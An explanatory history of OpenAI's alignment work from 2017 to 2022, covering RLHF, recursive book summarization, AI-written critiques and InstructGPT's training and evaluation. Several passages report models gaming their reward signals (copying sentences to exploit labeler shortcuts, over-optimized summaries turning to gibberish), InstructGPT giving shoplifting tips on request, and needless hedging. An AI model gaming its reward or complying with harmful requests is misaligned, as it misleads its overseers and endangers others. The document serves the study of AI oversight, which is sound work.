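# OpenAI's alignment research in 2021 and 2022, from Jan Leike's arrival through InstructGPT to ChatGPT

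## OpenAI's human-feedback research and the change of leadership, 2017 to early 2021

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Its stated mission is to build artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, and to make it safe. Alignment means making an AI system act as the people it serves intend. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's alignment team trained language models to summarize whole books and follow written instructions. The instruction-following models, InstructGPT, became the default for OpenAI's paying customers in January 2022, and the same line of work contributed to ChatGPT ten months later.

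Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded a competitor, Anthropic. Jan Leike joined from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, early in 2021 to lead alignment. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the work that followed made AI safer, or mostly made it more capable and easier to sell. The main method in dispute dates from 2017, and Leike and Amodei had worked on it together.

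### Next-token prediction and its limits

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that this produces a model that can generate text resembling random web pages.

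That objective does not refer to what the user wants. Leike's stock example was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. He told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that GPT-3 might well respond with more requests of the same kind, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is quite a good guess about how a web page would continue, since a line like that could easily come from a list of similar lines, but it is useless as an answer. According to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*, InstructGPT responded with a simple sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures.

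GPT-3 could often still do the task if the user wrote the request as the start of a document whose most likely next lines were the answer. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), gives invented but realistic examples of the prompts customers typed into the API, the paid interface through which outside developers use OpenAI's models. In one, meant to produce a simple summary, the user writes that their second-grader asked what a passage meant, pastes in the passage, and stops just where the plain-language version would start. Another lists three companies, gives the category for the first two, and leaves the third blank. People got good at writing such prompts, but it took skill. Ouyang and colleagues call the model's training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page differs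 from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains the model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. In the version OpenAI eventually used for InstructGPT, paid contractors called labelers first write example answers to a set of prompts. The model then learns to imitate these demonstrations in a step called supervised fine-tuning, which resembles the original training except that the text is a small set of good answers.

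Next the model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a labeler says which is better. Researchers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. Training raises the scores of outputs that labelers preferred and lowers the scores of the others. The gap between two scores then predicts how likely a person is to prefer one output to the other, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

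The last step uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This saves human labor because no person reads these answers. In the 2020 project described below, the model wrote a million summaries during this step, while labelers supplied about 65,000 comparisons.

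The reward model has seen only a narrow range of text and can give high scores to rubbish, so researchers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it grows as the language model drifts away from its starting point. In its post on the 2020 project, OpenAI gave an example of optimization going too far. A 28-year-old had asked on Reddit whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, and the over-trained model's summary was a run of misspelled complaints, triple question marks and swearing.

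### From backflips to summaries

The first of the papers behind this recipe was a joint effort by OpenAI, where Paul Christiano and Amodei worked, and DeepMind, where Leike worked. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. The authors gave that feedback themselves, so the backflip result doesn't show what untrained raters can teach, though contractors supplied most of the human feedback in the paper's other experiments.

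Later projects took from this paper the reward model learned from comparisons, which people found easier to give consistently than scores, and a warning against gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. When the researchers did that, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The method did not yet include PPO or the KL penalty. The agents began with random behavior, so there was no reason to keep them close to it.

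A language model, by contrast, can already write before it receives any feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. They used PPO, with a KL penalty borrowed from earlier work on dialogue. Labelers judged only the style, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic by keeping the new model close to the original. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

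Summarization went less well. With 60,000 labels, the models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers," which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but liked them no better than the first three sentences of the source text. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy, in which case the models had been optimized partly for that shortcut. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labelers only 46% of the time.

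In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out to fix the labeling. They hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held video calls with them. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Labelers chose between two summaries this time, so random choices would agree 50% of the time, and the figures are not directly comparable with those of 2019. Training started from Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, so OpenAI did not have to pay for demonstrations. In the projects that followed, it paid labelers to write them.

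The main result was that a model trained with feedback outperformed a supervised model about ten times larger. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the larger supervised model. Some of the advantage of feedback came from length, since labelers tended to favor longer summaries and the models learned to write them. Correcting for length lowered the figure for the larger 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model from 70% to 65%, so most of the gain remained.

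Stiennon and colleagues say that longer-term worries about misaligned AI were part of their motive, and they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to become subtler and more dangerous. But their immediate result was a cheaper way to improve a product than training a bigger model. They left later projects a tested pipeline and a practice of working closely with labelers. OpenAI also identified the next problem, tasks whose results people cannot easily judge, and proposed giving AI tools to the people evaluating them.

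### The departures and Leike's arrival

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced in an organizational update that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which they had told the company would "probably focus less on product development and more on research." OpenAI also made Mira Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described making AI safer as a key part of her new role, and the company said it wanted to integrate research, product and safety more closely. OpenAI, which had released its first commercial product that year, was thus tying safety work to products as a group of its researchers left for a project expected to focus less on them. The company gave no reason for the split in the update, and its single sentence about the new project is not enough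 to infer one.

The update named only Dario Amodei. Readers pieced together the rest in a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, from tweets, LinkedIn profiles and hearsay, so the exact months are uncertain. Jack Clark, who worked on policy, and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, announced their own departures. Contributors to the thread added Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann, then Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, whose profiles gave December, January and February as their last months. Several of these people had helped write the GPT-3 paper, but only Dario Amodei and Brown had co-written any of the three human-feedback papers.

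Christiano left separately. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, whose board he has since joined. *Paul Christiano*, a profile by METR, an evaluation group he once advised, describes the job more narrowly, as running the language model alignment team. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) says he was working full-time on a new nonprofit by 27 April 2021, so he left OpenAI in the first four months of that year.

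When the news reached the forum thread, one reader wondered what alignment research OpenAI had left. Another replied that Leike had recently joined and would lead the team. According to Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and on recursive reward modeling, a proposal to use AI assistants to help people judge harder tasks.

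### How much of the team was new

The author lists of five papers from 2017 to 2022 only partly support the idea that Leike rebuilt a gutted team. The table shows everyone who co-wrote at least two of these papers. The later two are *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) and the InstructGPT paper.

| Author | 2017, robots and games | 2019, GPT-2 | 2020, Reddit posts | 2021, books | 2022, InstructGPT |
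|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dario Amodei | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Tom Brown | yes | yes | | | |
| Jan Leike | yes | | | yes | yes |
| Jeff Wu | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Daniel Ziegler | | yes | yes | yes | |
| Nisan Stiennon | | yes | yes | yes | |
| Alec Radford | | yes | yes | | |
| Long Ouyang | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Ryan Lowe | | | yes | yes | yes |

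Six of the seven people who wrote the 2021 paper had also written the 2020 one, and the seventh was Leike. The departures did not remove the people who knew how to run this method. The larger turnover came with the 2022 InstructGPT paper. Of its twenty authors, only Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano had been on the 2020 paper, and Ziegler and Stiennon, the first two names in 2019, were no longer listed. Author lists lag behind events, and Christiano and Askell both appear on the 2022 paper with a note that they did their work before leaving. Still, the team got a new leader in 2021 but was not rebuilt, and "expanded" describes 2022 better.

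The instruction-following project also began before Leike arrived. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and Leike say that an early InstructGPT model went onto the API in January 2021. OpenAI had trained it only on demonstrations, without a reward model. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything resembling an instruction, so labelers had to write the first prompts as well as the answers. They based some of the prompts on uses that applicants had described when they joined the API waiting list. Because this work takes time, most of it almost certainly happened in 2020, under the old leadership. OpenAI then used the prompts that customers typed into the beta model to train its successors.

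Ouyang and colleagues name Lowe and Leike as the team leads for InstructGPT. Schulman is a co-author of the InstructGPT paper but not one of its nine primary authors. He told Patel that GPT-2 had left him unsure about language models, and that he and his team shifted their work toward them only after GPT-3, beginning the work that led to chat. Leike, the incoming head of alignment, and Christiano, the outgoing head, managed the book project.

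## Summarizing whole books as a test of scalable oversight, 2021

In 2020, labelers comparing summaries of Reddit posts could read the whole post before choosing. To judge a summary of a novel, a labeler has to have read the novel, and OpenAI's labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book, plus another hour to summarize it. RLHF becomes very expensive when outputs take this long to check. In September 2021, Wu and colleagues published an attempt to avoid this problem.

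They call the general problem scalable oversight, a term from a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano, Schulman and three others. Leike told Filan in 2023 that he uses the term for a set of techniques in which AI helps people evaluate difficult tasks. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the project's announcement, explains that OpenAI was working on the problem because people will have more trouble spotting subtle problems in models' outputs as the tasks get more complex, and some of those problems could do harm once a model is in use.

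### Two proposals from 2018

The project drew on two earlier ideas. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. To compare two designs for a public transit system, for example, the person might ask separate copies about cost, usefulness and risks. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. The paper's experiments used only five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a small network, and a hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions. The training worked without an outside source of correct answers, but the paper acknowledges that it gave no evidence on whether people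 can break up real tasks.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling. Researchers first use human feedback to train an assistant on an easy task. The assistant then helps people judge a second model on a harder task, the second model helps them judge a third, and so on. One example in the paper was an agent that writes fantasy novels. Its user would judge each novel with the help of assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The book project trained something close to the plot-summarizing assistant. The proposal assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. The paper left open whether one assistant's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next model.

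### How the model summarized a book

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, so a program cut each book into short passages, where possible at chapter boundaries or other breaks. The model summarized each passage. The program then joined consecutive summaries, the model summarized those, and the process repeated until one summary remained. This method, called task decomposition, splits a task into smaller ones whose results help with the whole. The summaries form a tree, with passages of the book at the bottom and the final summary at the top. Along with each text, the model received as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit, for context on the story so far.

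A 100,000-word book is about 133,000 tokens. The table shows how such a book would be summarized, using the passage sizes, groupings and length limits from Wu and colleagues. The output lengths are illustrative and fit their aim of shortening the text five- to tenfold at each step, and somewhat less at the top.

| Level | Tasks | Input to each task | Output of each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | about 220 | 600 tokens of the book | 100 tokens (limit 128) |
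| First summaries of summaries | 20 | 11 summaries, 1,100 tokens | 150 tokens (limit 192) |
| Second summaries of summaries | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries, 1,000 tokens | 200 tokens (limit 384) |
| Whole book | 1 | 3 summaries, 600 tokens | 200 tokens (limit 384) |

A labeler judging the last step reads about 450 words instead of 100,000. Every task is to shorten a text, so the team could train one model for all levels. It had first tried separate models for the two lowest levels, but these worked less well.

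For each training example, the team picked one task from the tree and collected a demonstration or a comparison for it. It then applied supervised fine-tuning and RLHF much as in 2020. The team began with the opening passages of books, because an untrained model's summaries would have been too poor to use as inputs for the higher levels. Next it added the first summary of summaries, which covers the first 10 to 13 passages. Wu and colleagues call this part of the tree the first subtree. Finally, the team trained on the full tree.

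Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text was itself made up of summaries, so labelers treated any mistakes in it as fact. Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to use the lower summaries as an aid and go back to the book when something looked wrong. They put this off because their models could not take in enough text and it would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

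### Ratings on 40 new books

For the main test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. These were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, so the model couldn't draw on what it had already learned about them, as it did with famous books. When the researchers changed many characters' names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

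Two labelers read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The team tested models with 175 billion and 6 billion parameters, each in three versions: supervised training only, RLHF on the first subtree, and RLHF on the full tree. More than 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and more than 15% scored 5. Each model wrote 120 summaries, three per book, so 5% is six summaries. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones. RLHF clearly beat supervised training at the larger size and beat it by less at the smaller size, though the RLHF models had also learned from more data.

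The team also used BookSum, a benchmark that automatically compares a system's summaries with reference summaries. The three ROUGE scores measure overlap in wording (single words, word pairs and longer sequences), while BERTScore estimates similarity in meaning. T5 is a Google language model that BookSum's creators had fine-tuned on the benchmark. The "oracle" selects the sentences from the book that best match the reference summary, which shows roughly how well a system could score by copying sentences.

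| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying oracle | 46.62 | 9.17 | 18.31 | 0.082 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 39.46 | 7.69 | 13.77 | 0.060 |
| 175B, RLHF on full tree | 41.51 | 10.46 | 16.88 | 0.182 |
| 175B, RLHF on first subtree | 43.19 | 10.63 | 17.10 | 0.178 |
| 6B, RLHF on full tree | 36.79 | 7.22 | 14.84 | 0.125 |

These were the best results on BookSum at the time, but they are weaker evidence than the ratings. The final summaries were much shorter than the references, so the team joined together the summaries from one level down and submitted those. The team also could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of the material in training. On NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about books and films, GPT-3 scored close to or above the best published results on every measure without being shown any summary.

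A side experiment on how best to use labelers' time mattered more for later work. Many of the Reddit summaries used to train the supervised models of 2020 were poor, so part of the advantage of feedback might have come from bad examples. This time the same trained labelers supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. On the opening passages, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were also over three times as fast to collect. A demonstration took 6.5 minutes including reading, while a comparison took 1.8 minutes when labelers made three for the same passage. After about 10,000 demonstrations, a lab would therefore do better to have its labelers make comparisons.

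### Where splitting the task went wrong

Training on the full tree did no better than training on the first subtree, and the last full-tree model with 175 billion parameters was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest several causes, including too little tuning and noisy comparisons at higher levels, where labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. They also could not rule out a bug. Encouragingly, feedback on the opening of a book was enough for the model to handle the rest. But scalable oversight has to work at the higher levels, where labelers rely most on a machine's account of text they have not read, and the extra feedback there did not help.

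Errors also compounded, and summaries of full books got significantly lower ratings than summaries at any single step. This was a discouraging answer, at least for this setup, to the question Leike had left open in 2018. Many of the full-book summaries read like lists of events. The models often confused characters or credited actions to the wrong person, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

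Splitting the books caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage, so it summarized this as a marriage proposal. A labeler at the next level, seeing only that summary, would have had no reason to object. Wu and colleagues also point to mysteries, where an early detail may prove important only at the end, and to gradual changes such as growing love or resentment, whose individual signs are too small to include in a chapter summary. Nonfiction did better, with the test's six nonfiction books ranking first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by average rating, even though the training books were mainly fiction. That may be because a chapter of history or argument makes more sense by itself, though six books are too few to be sure.

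The project is good evidence that splitting a task saves labor. The team estimated that the human time needed for 100,000 labels on parts of books would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books. The project is much weaker evidence that people can supervise work they cannot check directly. A program did the splitting, as in the 2018 toy problems, and summarizing is unusually easy to split because each part of the task is a smaller summarizing task. The team also needed some labelers who had read the books from start to finish to learn how often the model was wrong. On a task that nobody could check in full, such errors might have gone unnoticed.

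### From summaries to critiques

Wu, Ouyang and Leike next worked on helping evaluators who still have the original text in front of them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), they and their colleagues trained models to point out flaws in short summaries that each answered a question about a passage. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The same model learned to write both summaries and critiques by imitating labelers.

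In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight distinct critiques written by the model, which they could adopt or edit. The summaries came from the model, from labelers doing their best, and from labelers who had planted a subtle flaw. Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws. On the model's own summaries, labelers working alone found a flaw 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those with help found one 78% of the time and gave an average of 4.9.

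Labelers who see eight critiques may accept some bad ones, so the best test is the summaries with planted flaws, where the researchers knew what labelers ought to find. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help did not lead labelers to accept many more bad critiques.

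The experiment did not test whether assistance helped people compare summaries, as RLHF would require. Saunders and colleagues had tried comparisons first but found them harder to work with. They also did not train a summarizer on the assisted judgments. Judging a summary was a fairly easy task, since people needed only about ten minutes to do it unaided. In a forum post titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a former colleague of the team called the result "a promising sign of life" but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach would work for alignment in practice.

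Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could detect more flaws than they could explain. The researchers had a model write two summaries and choose one, either by predicting whether each contained a flaw or by writing critiques, which people then judged for validity and severity. Predicting flaws led to better choices, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Part of the gap may be harmless, since a model could learn that certain writing styles tend to go with flawed summaries. The gap was reversed on simple addition and reading-comprehension questions. Still, a model that detects a problem but can't describe it is of limited use to the person relying on it.

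Research from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on how much AI help improves human evaluation. In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT, a stronger critic for computer code, and reviewers who used it did better than reviewers working alone. But according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the person and the critic together did no better than the critic by itself. In the human studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), none of the more elaborate methods beat letting people consult the model. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of several oversight methods in simple games. Debate between AI systems did best in those tests, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

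## How InstructGPT was trained and tested, 2021 to March 2022

A typical InstructGPT prompt was short. Half of those used to train the reward model were no longer than 64 tokens, or about 50 words. People could judge most answers directly, so nobody had to split the tasks up as with books. The difficulty was that InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed, while the summarization models did only one thing. Labelers classified 46% of customer prompts as requests for new text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% as open questions, 11% as requests for ideas, and only 4% as requests for a summary.

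Ouyang and colleagues published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. OpenAI had trained the models it made its default in January on the same human feedback but with a slightly different method, so the numbers below apply only to the paper's models.

### Prompts, labelers and whose preferences they were

Most of the customer prompts came from people using the January 2021 beta model on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. A notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. The team removed personal information, took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, and tested the models only on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

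| Step | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration for each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The total of about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning somewhat overstates their variety. Labelers often wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training prompts from it by picking different sets of examples. Customers supplied a much larger share of the prompts in the later steps, 80% and then 100%.

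OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose people who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, and who wrote good answers to sensitive prompts. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned the preferences of these labelers, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, customers came off a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. The researchers also note that a customer may want something that end users don't, such as a model that keeps people on a site for as long as possible. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most of the comparisons, which made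 it hard to see where people disagreed. VentureBeat, a technology news site, objected at the time that the researchers had not investigated how labelers might have introduced bias. It cited research in which the average annotator was more likely to label phrases in African-American Vernacular English as toxic.

The paper says in its defense that it aimed to show RLHF can align a model with a particular group, and did not claim that this was the right group. This is fair as a defense of the method but weaker as a defense of OpenAI, which was making such models the default for all its customers.

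### From rankings to a score

In the 2020 summarization project, labelers compared two outputs at a time. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine at a time, which was much faster per comparison. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four outputs yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The 33,000 ranked prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties.

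These comparisons overlap heavily, since each of nine outputs appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also meant that the reward model had to score each output only once. Training then minimized this quantity:

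$$L(\theta)=E\left[\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big(-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)\big)\right]$$

In each pair, the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives the score $s_w$ to the output the labeler preferred and $s_l$ to the other. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The sum covers all the pairs from one prompt, and dividing by the number of pairs stops prompts with long rankings from dominating. $E$ is the average over all the prompts.

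If the reward model scores one output 1 point above another, it predicts a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the first. The loss for that pair is 0.31 if the labeler does prefer it and 1.31 if not. A gap of 3 points corresponds to a 95% chance, with a loss of only 0.05 if the prediction is right. Widening a gap that is already large and in the right direction therefore reduces the loss only a little, while correcting a confident mistake reduces it much more.

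The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model because training was unstable at 175 billion. To see how well it generalized to new labelers, they divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four at a time, and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the others. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the model probably couldn't have been much more accurate.

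### Training against the score

The last step began from a model that had made two passes through the demonstrations. It wrote about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt, and PPO adjusted its parameters to increase this quantity:

$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{RL}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

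$\pi^{RL}$ is the model in training, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the supervised model it started from. The first term, $r_\theta(x,y)$, is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which compares how likely the two models are to write the same answer. If the new model gives each token of a 100-token answer 1.5 times the probability that the old one did, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for the whole answer is about 40.5. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the penalty is 0.81 points, so the change is worthwhile only if the new answer scores at least that much higher. The team tried other values, and labelers gave poor ratings when $\beta$ was 0 or 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

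The last term, which was new, trained the model to keep predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data while it learned from customer prompts. Its weight, $\gamma$, was set at 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues use the name InstructGPT only for models trained with this term.

### What labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. A skilled user could get better outputs from GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples ahead of the request. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best prompt, and they used the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this prompt 71% of the time.

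Customers had written the test prompts for an instruction-following model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. It also recruited new labelers, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did. So the models had learned more than the individual tastes of the 40 original labelers, although the new labelers came from the same two vendors and did not represent the wider public well.

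Other researchers had been teaching models to follow instructions with FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rephrased as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models on about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than a model trained only on OpenAI's demonstrations. The researchers attributed this to academic datasets favoring tasks a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' use. But InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same source as the test. The result is good evidence for collecting data from real users, but weaker evidence that comparisons are better than academic data in general.

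InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much or went along with false premises. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed several possibilities. (GPT-3 had answered that pumpkins are strong magnets.) When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before noting that no hard evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model may then have learned to favor hedging even when the answer was obvious. They attribute the sock answer to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

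### Truthfulness, toxicity and obedience

Truthfulness improved most clearly on closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results were less clear on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT was truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, but its results section describes the gains in the human evaluation as small but significant. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. Two of the benchmark's creators had told the team that automatic scoring overstated the improvement.

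To test for toxicity, the team gave the models the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, and had the models complete them. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked for a respectful continuation. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' average scores from an automatic toxicity detector. Higher scores mean more toxic text.

| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
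|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT did about as well as GPT-3 on tests of bias, and worse when it was told to be respectful. The tests used pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she," and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between them. The worse result may only mean that InstructGPT was more certain of its choices, whether or not they fitted a stereotype, so the tests are weak evidence in either direction.

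The toxicity scores are what one would expect from a model that had learned to follow instructions. The researchers illustrated the problem with a prompt asking how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 responded with more questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical tips. GPT-3's failure to follow requests had provided some protection against misuse, which the training removed.

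Ouyang and colleagues call this obedience perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. It resulted from their decision to have labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training. In the final evaluations, labelers instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those. The team left refusals for later work, partly because the same text can be harmful in a chatbot and useful for training a toxicity filter, and partly because a model trained to refuse might also refuse innocent requests.

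### The alignment tax

Training on customer prompts made the models worse at some other tasks. Performance lost by aligning a model is called an alignment tax, and Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high one would push developers toward unaligned models. They used the pretraining term to reduce the tax. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored on four academic benchmarks, with worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better in every row.

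| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO without pretraining data | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, was a simpler remedy than training on the original data, but it did not work. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not restore the lost performance, and the reward fell sharply.

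Some alignment tax remained, though. Without worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, while GPT-3 scored 27.5. The model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning did not cause most of the loss.

Training InstructGPT took far less computation than training GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and PPO with pretraining data took 60, or 1.6% of GPT-3's total. OpenAI argued that so little computation could not teach GPT-3 much that was new, so the training mostly "unlocks" abilities it already had.

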